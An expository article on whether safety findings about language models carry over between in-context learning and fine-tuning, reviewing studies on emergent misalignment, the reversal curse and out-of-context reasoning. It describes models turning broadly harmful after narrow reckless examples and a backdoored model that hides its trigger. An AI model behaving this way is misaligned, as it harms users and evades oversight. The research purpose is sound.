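# Do alignment findings transfer between in-context learning and fine-tuning?

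## Teaching a model through its prompt or through its weights

In-context learning (ICL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are two ways of adapting a large language model with examples. In ICL, a person puts the examples in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and leaves the model unchanged. In SFT, a person trains the model further on the examples, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The same examples can be used for either. Researchers who study the safety of language models often work with only one of these methods, and readers easily take the result as a fact about the model in general, but whether it holds for the other method has to be tested.

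### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text x, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y, consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, is therefore a product:

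p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given", and θ stands for the weights.

Developers first set the weights by pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. The result is a base model, which continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways to turn a base model into an assistant. A developer can write the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model continue the Assistant's next turn. Researchers did this in 2021 with a prompt that opened with fourteen conversations in which the Assistant was helpful. Or the developer can adjust the weights until the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developer wants, which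 is called post-training. Developers have had both options since the first assistants. Below, θ means the weights an experimenter starts with, whether or not they have been post-trained.

### The examples in a prompt

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of ordinary questions paired with bad answers. In one pair, a user who is thinking of opening a savings account for a child's education asks for a recommendation, and the answer recommends cryptocurrency instead. Suppose an experimenter has sixteen such questions about savings, each with a reckless answer. Each pair is a demonstration, and the sixteen together are the dataset D.

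For ICL, the experimenter writes out the demonstrations one after another. In the layout that Afonin and colleagues used, each question stands after the label "Prompt" and each answer after the label "Response", with a blank line between demonstrations. The test question x comes last. Here it has nothing to do with money: the user's nephew has just eaten peanuts and complains that his throat feels weird. A final "Response" label follows with nothing after it, and the model fills the gap by computing

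p_θ(y | D, x)

one token at a time. The weights are the same before and after. D has changed only the text on which the model bases its predictions.

The vocabulary for this comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It calls a prompt "few-shot" if it has several demonstrations, "one-shot" if it has one and "zero-shot" if it has only an instruction. The general term is k-shot, where k is the number of demonstrations, so the savings prompt is 16-shot. The word "learning" may be too strong. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in pre-training, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats ICL as activating knowledge the model already has.

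### The same examples as training data

For SFT, the experimenter takes the same sixteen demonstrations and feeds them to the model singly or in small batches. The model receives a savings question and computes the probability of each token of the reckless answer. A loss function then turns these probabilities into one number, which is high when the model was unlikely to produce that answer. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

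loss = − log p_θ(y₁ | x) − log p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

If the next token in the answer is "crypto" and a cautious model gives it a probability of 0.01, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it adds only about 0.7. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights a short step in that direction. The learning rate sets the length of the step.

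One pass through all the demonstrations is an epoch. The number of epochs varies a good deal: Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, trained for fifty and then used the best one, while they criticise earlier comparisons for stopping after a single epoch. At the end the model has new weights, θ∗(D). The experimenter puts the savings questions away and gives the new model the peanut question alone:

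p_θ∗(y | x)

After fine-tuning, the model's output is no longer conditioned on D, so the reckless savings answers can affect the medical answer only through the weights.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, write the new weights as a function of the starting weights, the dataset D and a configuration, which covers settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. One dataset can therefore produce many different fine-tuned models. Prompting also involves choices, such as the order of the demonstrations, the separators between them and the randomness of token sampling. These choices hardly overlap with the fine-tuning settings, so experimenters cannot hold the two sets equal. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compare each regime at its own best setting. This is reasonable for measuring ability but less obviously right for measuring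 harm, where the typical setting may matter more than the one that teaches the data best.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The name is short for low-rank adaptation. Let W₀ be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and d columns. LoRA replaces it with

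W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and the rank r is a small number. In the largest GPT-3 model d is 12,288, so a square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries. With r = 4, B and A have about 98,000 between them. B starts at zero, which means that the model is identical to the original when training begins, and only A and B change after that. LoRA counts as fine-tuning because the weights in use are different afterwards, and Hu and colleagues expect it to approach full fine-tuning as r grows.

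An in-context experiment and a fine-tuning experiment can differ in chat format even when they use the same demonstrations D. A post-trained assistant receives conversations in which markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Fine-tuning on such data puts the savings question in the user's turn and the reckless answer in the assistant's, and the loss above counts only the answer's tokens. Afonin and colleagues instead put all their demonstrations in the first user message. The bad answers are then part of the user's text, whereas in fine-tuning they are replies the assistant is trained to give. An experimenter could narrow this gap by writing the demonstrations into the prompt as earlier assistant turns, a variant that Afonin and colleagues say they did not test.

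### Persistence, cost and access

A prompt affects the model only while it is in the context. If the experimenter deletes the sixteen demonstrations, the next conversation starts from the original model. Fine-tuned weights affect every conversation until somebody replaces them, including conversations with users who don't know about the training data. With LoRA, the original weights W₀ are simple to restore by subtracting BA.

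Ghosh and colleagues note that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation during training, while ICL takes a lot during use because the model has to process the demonstrations along with each new question. LoRA has considerably reduced the resources needed for training. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used it to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and with r = 4 the file that stores one adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Even so, trying twenty datasets requires twenty training jobs with fine-tuning, compared with writing twenty prompts for ICL.

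Fine-tuning also tends to use more data than in-context learning. A prompt has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can take in at once. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens held between 10 and 100 demonstrations, while fine-tuning datasets usually contained thousands to hundreds of thousands. Windows have grown since, but prompts still tend to contain far fewer examples than fine-tuning datasets. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned on 6,000 coding examples, while the main prompts of Afonin and colleagues held sixteen demonstrations. If two such studies disagree, the difference in the amount of data is as plausible an explanation as the difference in regime.

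Anyone who can send text to a model can use ICL. Fine-tuning requires either the weights and suitable hardware or a training service from the developer, and Afonin and colleagues note that developers of closed models do not always offer one. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company no longer admits new users to its fine-tuning platform, though existing fine-tuned models will run until it retires their base models. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve training jobs on January 6, 2027. After that, outside researchers who want to know how training would change an OpenAI model will have to rely mostly on prompts and on experiments with models whose weights are public.

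### What it means for a finding to transfer

An alignment finding is an empirical claim about a model's safety-relevant behaviour, such as harmful advice, dishonesty or bias. An example is "Sixteen reckless answers about savings make this model give dangerous medical advice." The peanut question is out-of-distribution (OOD) here, meaning that it differs in kind from the demonstrations. Mukherjee and colleagues count a domain as outside the training data if the dataset has no examples from it. Afonin and colleagues apply a similar rule to prompts: when the demonstrations concern money, they drop test questions about money. In ordinary language, the boundary between domains is a matter of judgement, since a question about medical insurance could be considered medical or financial. Ghosh and colleagues therefore prefer artificial languages, where they can calculate how far the test material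 lies from the demonstrations.

Emergent misalignment (EM) is broad harmful behaviour that appears after someone adapts a model on a narrow set of bad examples. A reckless reply about the peanuts would count, unlike one about savings. Betley and colleagues introduced the term for fine-tuned models, and Afonin and colleagues extended it to prompted ones.

A persona is a character, with its own manner and values, that a model can express in its answers. Mukherjee and colleagues identify a persona by a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description such as "unsafe" can capture. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it by the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

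A finding transfers if it was made in one regime and also holds in the other, but "holds" can mean several things. Let h₀ be the share of a fixed list of test questions that the original model answers harmfully, h_ICL the share with D in the prompt, and h_SFT the share after training on D.

- **Direction:** h_ICL − h₀ and h_SFT − h₀ have the same sign. The data makes the model worse in both regimes, or better in both.
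- **Size:** the two differences are also about equal.
- **Mechanism:** the same process inside the model produces both changes.

A finding can transfer in direction without transferring in size or mechanism, as some invented figures show. Suppose the original model gives no harmful answers, the prompted model gives 5% and the fine-tuned model gives 40%. The effect has the same direction in both adapted models but differs in size. Now suppose both adapted models give 20%. The sizes match, but the mechanisms may still differ. The prompted model may be continuing a pattern of bad answers in its input, while training may have shifted the persona that all the fine-tuned model's replies express. An instruction to put safety first might then stop the prompted model's harmful answers but have no effect on the fine-tuned model's. Identifying the mechanism therefore requires evidence other than the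 rates, such as the models' internal activations or the results of trying the same remedy on both.

Comparing the size of an effect between ICL and fine-tuning also requires a measure that means the same thing in both. Loss is a poor measure for this. Ghosh and colleagues explain that fine-tuning changes the weights used to compute the loss, while ICL changes the input, so a lower loss under one method does not show that the model has learned more from it. The share of harmful answers is a safer measure, provided that the test questions and the standard for "harmful" stay fixed.

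Transfer has practical value because testing a prompt takes less compute than a training run. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on a customer's records could first put a sample of them in a prompt and ask some unrelated questions. Harmful answers are a useful warning only if the direction of the effect transfers. The size of the effect must also transfer if the company wants to estimate how often the trained model would misbehave, and the mechanism must transfer if it wants to test a remedy in the prompt and then rely on it in training. Harmless answers are the riskier result, because the company may then go ahead with a dataset that causes harm only through fine-tuning.

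Deployed systems also use both regimes at once. Betley and colleagues describe narrow fine-tuning as common practice in industry. Afonin and colleagues observe that ICL is central to chatbots, tool-using agents and systems that retrieve documents into the prompt, where bad examples can arrive without anyone intending harm. The answer a user sees may come from p_θ∗(y | D′, x), where one dataset has shaped the weights and another, D′, is in the prompt. Safety tests of the fine-tuned model with an empty prompt, or of the original model with D′ in the prompt, do not cover this case.

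## What matched comparisons show about generalisation

Generalisation is what a model does with inputs that were not among its demonstrations. Most alignment findings concern generalisation, since a model is expected to repeat the savings advice it has just seen. Researchers have compared how ICL and fine-tuning generalise from harmless material such as grammar, invented facts and short inferences. Some found fine-tuning better, some found ICL better, and some found no difference. Poorly matched experiments account for part of this disagreement. The rest persists in better-matched experiments and seems to depend on what the model has to learn from the examples.

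### Matching the two regimes

A fair comparison of in-context learning and fine-tuning uses the same model and demonstrations for both, gives each method its best settings, and scores them with a measure that means the same thing for each. Early comparisons often used different models. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) describes one that compared a prompted GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, to a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, with 350 million. GPT-3 had only a few demonstrations, while RoBERTa-large had a full training set. GPT-3 coped better with out-of-distribution inputs, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning was more robust. Mosbach and colleagues accept this as a result about those two models but not about the two methods. Another study reached a similar conclusion and added that size hardly affected how well fine-tuned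 models generalise, but it did not go beyond 1.5 billion weights. Ghosh and colleagues found that several papers had the opposite bias, crediting fine-tuning with an advantage that came from unequal model sizes or numbers of examples.

Giving both methods the same data is harder. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, 32 examples from one dataset were too long for the OPT models' context window. Matching the data therefore usually means cutting the fine-tuning set down to what fits in a prompt. This isolates the effect of the learning method, but it removes fine-tuning's usual advantage of being able to use more data, so a matched result may understate the effect of a full training run.

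The choice of score is still in dispute. Ghosh and colleagues reject loss as a common measure, for the reasons given above. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, argue that loss can serve if experimenters measure it as a saving from a common starting point. Take a held-out question x with the right answer y. The gain from each regime, in bits, is

gain_ICL = log₂ p_θ(y | D, x) − log₂ p_θ(y | x)

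gain_SFT = log₂ p_θ∗(y | x) − log₂ p_θ(y | x)

Both formulas subtract the same term, which is the original model's log-probability without any demonstrations. Chlon and Huang prove that the average gain in either regime equals

information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

The stored information is what the model's record of the prompt, or its new weights, contains about this particular answer. Prior repair is the improvement from learning what answers look like in general, for instance that they are always "Yes" or "No". Even a context with no information about the question can provide it. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction possible from the stored information.

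This split only partly answers the objection to using loss. The two gains are comparable as measures of prediction, but a larger gain may only reflect more prior repair. Chlon and Huang found that fine-tuning GPT-2 saved 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more than the prompt did, and they attributed the difference to prior repair that the prompted model had not realised. A test in which the model has to tell right answers from wrong ones is a safer measure of what it has learned.

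### Classification with sixteen examples

Mosbach and colleagues removed the mismatch in size by using the same seven OPT models for both regimes. The models had between 125 million and 30 billion weights and were all pre-trained on the same data. The main task was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The team drew sixteen demonstrations from one of two standard datasets, MNLI or RTE. In both regimes the model answered by giving more probability to "Yes" or to "No". Results depend heavily on which examples are in the set, so the team repeated each run with ten different samples. Fine-tuning lasted 40 epochs.

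The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used HANS, a dataset that exposes a shortcut. A model can do well on ordinary inference data by checking whether the two sentences share the same words, but this fails on HANS. For example, "The nurse thanked the banker" has the same words as "The banker thanked the nurse" but does not follow from it, so a model that relies on shared words will wrongly answer "Yes".

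On the original datasets, in-context learning and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy, with the prompted 30B model averaging 71.4% on MNLI and 61.7% on RTE. On HANS, most models prompted with MNLI examples scored close to what they would have got by always giving the more common answer. Only the 30B model did well, and only in four of its ten runs. In contrast, most MNLI fine-tuning runs on models with at least 6.7 billion parameters scored at least as high on HANS as on MNLI.

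The paper also compares prompted models of every size with fine-tuned models of every size, which shows how the earlier conclusions arose. The figures below are the fine-tuned model's average HANS accuracy minus the prompted model's, in percentage points.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 125M | −11 | −7 |
| 30B | 6.7B | +2 | +3 |
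| 6.7B | 6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| 13B | 13B | +11 | +8 |
| 30B | 30B | −2 | 0 |

When the models are the same size, fine-tuning generalises much better than in-context learning (ICL) at 6.7B and 13B parameters, and equally well at 30B. ICL appears to generalise better if the largest model is prompted and the smallest is fine-tuned.

Some of the paper's other results favour fine-tuning more strongly, but they depend on a generous way of choosing among checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training. The table uses the checkpoint that did best on ordinary data. In their main plots, Mosbach and colleagues instead used the one with the best HANS score, so the OOD test itself helped select the fine-tuned model. They acknowledge that doing this with a full test set is unrealistic, and they show that 50 OOD examples are enough to identify a good checkpoint. Someone worried about an unknown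 kind of misbehaviour does not have those 50 examples, so the table is the better guide for safety work.

The pattern held for LoRA, which performed much like full fine-tuning, and for most sizes of a second model family, Pythia. It did not hold on a third dataset, which tests paraphrase recognition. There, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer. Ghosh and colleagues object that the study has no score that can be compared between regimes. This matters less here than it would for loss, because choosing between "Yes" and "No" already tests whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A more serious limit is that the study's only OOD inputs are ones that contradict a surface cue.

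### Invented grammars

Ghosh and colleagues invented formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by rewriting rules, so that the task could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. In one grammar, the symbol A10 becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", with equal probability, and A11 becomes "6 5" or "6 4 5". Higher-level rules set the order of these pieces, so A13 becomes A10 A12 A11 or A12 A11 A10. To generate a string, a program begins with a start symbol and applies rules until only digits remain. The model receives only the finished strings, with no instructions, and has to learn the pattern from them.

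The team combined two grammars with three alphabets (digits, Latin letters and tokens that were rare in pre-training) to get six languages. They tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 1 to 1,024 training strings, doubling the number each time. They used the same strings for fine-tuning and ICL. For ICL, they also tried repeating the strings in the prompt, much as training repeats them over several epochs, but this made the results worse.

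Their score, the discriminative test, checks whether a model gives valid strings a lower loss than nearly valid ones. To make the invalid strings, the researchers added, deleted or replaced a token in a valid string and used a parser to confirm that the result broke the grammar. The score is the AUC, the area under a curve that describes how well a classifier separates two groups. It has a simple reading. If s is a random valid string and s′ a random invalid one, then

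AUC = probability that loss(s) < loss(s′)

A model that has learned nothing scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The two losses being compared come from the same weights and the same kind of prompt, so anything that raises or lowers all of a model's losses together does not affect the score. The test is also useful because loss alone can be misleading. As the number of examples grew, the models' loss fell on both valid strings and close invalid ones, so a falling loss did not show that a model had learned this language rather than something similar.

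After enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model had an AUC above 0.99, and model family and size made little difference. ICL performance varied far more across models. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. On new strings from the training language, fine-tuning outperformed ICL in most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. ICL came close only in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

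For the OOD test, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar and scored the models on strings from the altered languages. In-context learning and fine-tuning scored nearly the same, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule. This tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has thoroughly learned the original grammar has no reason to recognise valid strings of a grammar with five different rules. A low score there is not a failure in the way a wrong answer on HANS is, since HANS keeps the task the same and changes only a misleading cue. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning did better on OOD inputs, as Mosbach and colleagues had found. They attribute the discrepancy to natural-language datasets, which models may have seen in pre-training and whose boundaries are vague. The difference between the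 two kinds of OOD test explains it at least as well.

They also compared inductive biases, the assumptions a learner falls back on where the examples leave the pattern open. For each model, they correlated the losses of the prompted and fine-tuned versions on the same test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of training strings rose. With few examples, roughly the same strings were easy or hard for both versions, but the versions diverged as each learned the language better. A prompt with a handful of demonstrations may therefore be a fair substitute for light fine-tuning but a poor one for thorough fine-tuning. The evidence for this is weaker than the AUC results because it uses raw losses, and Ghosh and colleagues leave repeating the comparison with the discriminative test to later work. They also tested only full fine-tuning of base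 models, whereas most alignment experiments use post-trained assistants and many use LoRA.

### Facts and the reversal curse

Every training string gives evidence of the grammar that produced it, but a fact may appear in only one sentence, and a model may need it in a different form. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training set had 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. Other facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible.

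When a question followed the order of the training sentence, the largest model gave the exact answer for 50.0% of the name-first facts and 96.7% of the description-first facts. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively. For the reversed name-first facts, the model's log-probability for the right name was no higher than for a random one. Different model sizes, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents did not help. This failure is called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A" as a result.

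The curse also affected instructions about behaviour. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. The models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time when the question came first, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first, as in "Answer with X when you see Y".

They offer only a sketch of an explanation, which starts from the training loss. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. The update may change the model's representation of A so that it includes information about B, but the loss doesn't depend on predicting A from B. A prompted model has the whole sentence in its context, whichever direction the question runs. In this setting, GPT-3 models of all sizes reversed the facts with 100% accuracy, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. This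 test was much easier, however, because the prompt contained three solved examples and the one relevant sentence, so the model didn't have to search for the fact.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison stricter. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the training documents either as fine-tuning data or together in one prompt. For the largest datasets, whose documents were partly redundant, the prompt contained a random eighth of them. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the correct option and to wrong ones, without showing it the options. On the celebrity facts from Berglund and colleagues, ICL scored close to perfect and ordinary fine-tuning close to zero.

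Guessing among four names would be right about a quarter of the time, so a score near zero is worse than chance. The original model performed near chance. Fine-tuning pushed it lower because some of the celebrities had appeared in training with their names at the end of the sentence, and the fine-tuned model chose those names whatever the description. The result therefore reflects both a learned tendency to give certain names and a failure to make the inference.

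ICL had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on a dataset of a hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test was whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use, and when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, ICL performed markedly worse. ICL's sensitivity to unfamiliar tokens in the grammar experiments is consistent with this explanation.

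The syllogism dataset had 69 examples like "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. ICL did much better than fine-tuning, though fine-tuning still beat chance, perhaps because word association alone gives the right conclusion for some forms of syllogism.

The richest dataset used 2,200 short articles to describe an invented world of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense words in place of the real ones. ICL was moderately better at reversals and syllogisms, but there was almost no difference when the model knew only a new category's parent and had to infer the rest. Fine-tuning alone managed some reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped, because a model that has read that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds even if it has only seen "birds include eagles". The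 reversal curse is thus most severe for isolated facts, which are less common in real training data than in laboratory datasets.

The form of the question also affects the result. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the same kind of celebrity facts, then asked for the name. When the training facts put the name first, the models answered 0.3% to 3.9% of open questions correctly, but 65% to 78% of multiple-choice questions that listed four names. The options turn a backward question into a forward one, since the model can start from each name and recall its description. When asked to write down a relevant fact before answering, the models usually wrote one that began with a name. When the training facts put the description first, multiple-choice accuracy was near chance, even though the same models answered 85% to 94% of open questions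 correctly. An experimenter could therefore report that a fine-tuned model knows a fact or that it doesn't, depending on the test format.

### Repairing the fine-tuned model

Lampinen and colleagues used ICL to close the gap. Before training, they prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also showed it the whole dataset and asked it to infer what followed from combining one document with the others. They then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model became about as accurate as the prompted one on the celebrity facts, and often more accurate on the invented world. The improvement required extra computation before training but no outside information.

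Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences also helped. If a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the second adds little to the loss and hardly changes the weights. When the two statements are separate training examples, both change the weights.

Directly reversing the training text also works. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) raised a 7B model's accuracy on name-first facts from 0% to nearly 100%. Description-first facts were harder, and only one of their methods, which reverses the order of random segments, succeeded, reaching about 70% accuracy.

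In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training that hides parts of a sentence and makes the model fill them in. Standard next-token training again left reversal accuracy near 0%. With the hidden-word method, Gemma-3 4B reached 45.0% on the celebrity facts and 16.7% on the nonsense comparisons. BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% and 60.2%. When the researchers never hid the first item, A, the model never had to predict it from B, and accuracy fell back to 0%.

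They then looked at the models' activations. The representation of "A is B" was no closer to that of "B is A" than to those of various other facts, and a linear classifier could not pick out any characteristic step from a fact to its reverse. This suggests that the model stores the two directions separately, though a nonlinear link remains possible. If they are stored separately, a repaired fine-tuned model and a prompted model can give the same answers by different mechanisms. The fine-tuned model has learned two associations, while the prompted model uses a single sentence in both directions. Their answers could differ again on a question that needs the fact in a third form.

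### Inference from scattered data

Fine-tuning does better than in-context learning when no single document contains the answer. Out-of-context reasoning means using information from training data to answer a prompt that does not contain it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) traces the idea to an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The inductive form is harder because the model has to infer something that the documents only hint at.

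*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used five tasks to test whether a fine-tuned model can infer a fact that no single training example reveals. In one task, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on distances between known cities and an unnamed place such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance could identify the place. When asked afterwards which city it was, the model answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five cities. It could also use what it had inferred. Given a choice between food from the city's country and food from neighbouring countries, it put 57% of the probability on the right one. The other tasks were to learn the bias of a coin from single flips, an arithmetic function from inputs and outputs, a mixture of two functions, and the values of hidden yes-or-no variables.

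The team then put training documents in the prompt instead. ICL did worse than fine-tuning on all five tasks, and it essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden variables. Lampinen and colleagues found the reverse, but their comparison was much fairer. Treutlein and colleagues' prompts held at most 200 documents, while their fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant ones. They also selected the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning, did not try to optimise the prompts, and did not let the model write out any reasoning. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better in context than GPT-3.5.

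The amount of data probably doesn't fully explain ICL's poor results, since ICL improved little or not at all between 10 and 200 documents. In the coin task, distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and the longest prompts could hold more than that. The ban on written reasoning seems a bigger handicap. A model that must answer at once has only a single pass through its layers for each token, even when it has to work out a city from a list of 200 distances. Current models routinely reason at length before they answer, so GPT-3.5's failure is weak evidence of how they would do with the same prompt.

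Wang and colleagues offer a simple explanation of how fine-tuning succeeds. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on several of these tasks and recorded what the added matrices contributed to the model's activations. The contributions lay along almost the same line for every token, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, so LoRA was in effect adding one fixed vector. Training a single vector directly, without LoRA, worked as well or better on most of the tasks. The researchers propose that the original model already represents the concept in question, such as a city or a taste for risk, and that training finds a direction that activates it. On this account, every document changes the weights slightly in the same way, and activating the concept also activates whatever else the model associates with it.

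This account also suggests that such inference should fail for concepts the original model does not represent, because training would have nothing to activate. The effect was fragile even for familiar concepts. On the city and function tasks, LoRA on a single well-chosen layer produced out-of-context reasoning, but LoRA on all layers produced almost none. A model with a hidden trigger for risky behaviour learned the behaviour but could not report that it had a trigger.

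Some versions of the task are close to alignment questions. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues describe and partly repeat, researchers fine-tuned a model to pick the risky option in a series of choices, without labelling it as risky. The model later described itself as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes this with inferring a hidden city, as the same ability to find a pattern that many training examples share.

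### Rules, facts and latent structure

These studies taught their models different kinds of things. In the grammar and sentence inference tasks, every demonstration is an instance of a rule, and the test is another instance of the same rule. Each training step makes the model more likely to apply that rule. Fine-tuning can go over the examples many times and keep improving, so it tends to match or beat ICL once there is enough data.

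An isolated fact is different because the fine-tuning loss covers only one use of it. Training a model to predict "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" after "Daphne Barrington" does not train it to predict the name from the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it in any way it can use text, including reversing it or combining it with neighbouring sentences. ICL has the advantage here, provided that the model can find the sentence.

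Each document carries only a little evidence about latent structure, such as the identity of City 50337. Fine-tuning adds up the small weight changes from many documents. A prompted model has to combine the evidence while it answers, which is difficult without written reasoning.

The models, scores and amounts of data also differed between the studies, so comparisons between them would be weak evidence for this explanation on their own. Two contrasts within single studies also support it. Treutlein and colleagues found that models trained on a function only in the forward direction could invert it, giving x for a known f(x), which seems to contradict the reversal curse. They suggest that the models had learned a simple function and already knew how to invert functions like it, whereas a celebrity's films can't be derived from her name. Lampinen and colleagues tested a made-up operation on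 formulas that resembles differentiation. With few examples, ICL did better than fine-tuning, as it had for facts. Adding examples hardly changed the ICL score but steadily improved the fine-tuning score, as one would expect for a rule.

The strength of the model also matters. In Gemini Flash-8B, a smaller version of Gemini, ICL did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some parts of the invented world, including syllogisms. Given this result and the wide spread of ICL scores in the grammar experiments, the method that generalises better in one model may generalise worse in another.

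For alignment research, the distinction between stated facts and hints affects what a prompt test can reveal about training. Suppose a developer wants to know the effect of training on documents that describe an assistant's faults. A model may use these stated facts more flexibly when they are in its prompt than after training on them, so the prompt test will tend to overstate what the trained model can do with them. With hints, the test may understate it. Treutlein and colleagues raise the case of a developer who removes every explicit mention of a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves indirect evidence scattered through it. Even if a model cannot name the missing fact when given 200 of the remaining documents in a prompt, a model trained on all of them may be able to.

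## Whether learning from a prompt is a hidden form of training

The comparisons above cover only particular datasets. To predict the effect of a dataset that nobody has tried in both regimes, a researcher needs a theory of what in-context learning and fine-tuning have in common, and there are two main candidates. According to the implicit gradient descent theory, a model performs something like a training run within its ordinary computation while it processes the prompt. According to the belief-updating theory, prompts and training both shift a model towards or away from concepts it already represents, such as a persona. If either theory is right, we have reason to expect alignment findings to transfer.

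### One training step inside an attention layer

Gradient descent is the training procedure described earlier, in which each step goes against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The theory starts from linear regression, where the learner gets pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i) and needs a weight w that makes w x_i close to y_i. The usual loss is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

where Σ means the sum over all demonstrations. Its gradient is

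dL/dw = Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i

At w = 0 this equals −Σ y_i x_i. One step against the gradient with learning rate η therefore gives

w₁ = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for a new input x_q, the query, is

w₁ x_q = η Σ y_i x_i x_q

Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the rule is to double the input. Then Σ y_i x_i = 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With η = 0.2, the new weight is 2, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 6, which is correct. Getting the correct answer depends on a well-chosen learning rate. With η = 0.1, the same step would give a weight of 1 and a prediction of 3.

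A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can arrive at the same 6 without changing any weights. Its attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones. The layer computes a key and a value for every earlier token and a query vector for the current one. It multiplies each key by the query vector to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Standard attention first converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, a step that linear attention leaves out. Now let each demonstration be one token with key x_i and value η y_i, and let the query vector be x_q. The output of linear attention is

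Σ (η y_i)(x_i x_q)

which is the prediction after one gradient step. In the example, the first pair contributes 0.2 × 2 × (1 × 3) = 1.2 and the second 0.2 × 4 × (2 × 3) = 4.8, which add up to 6.

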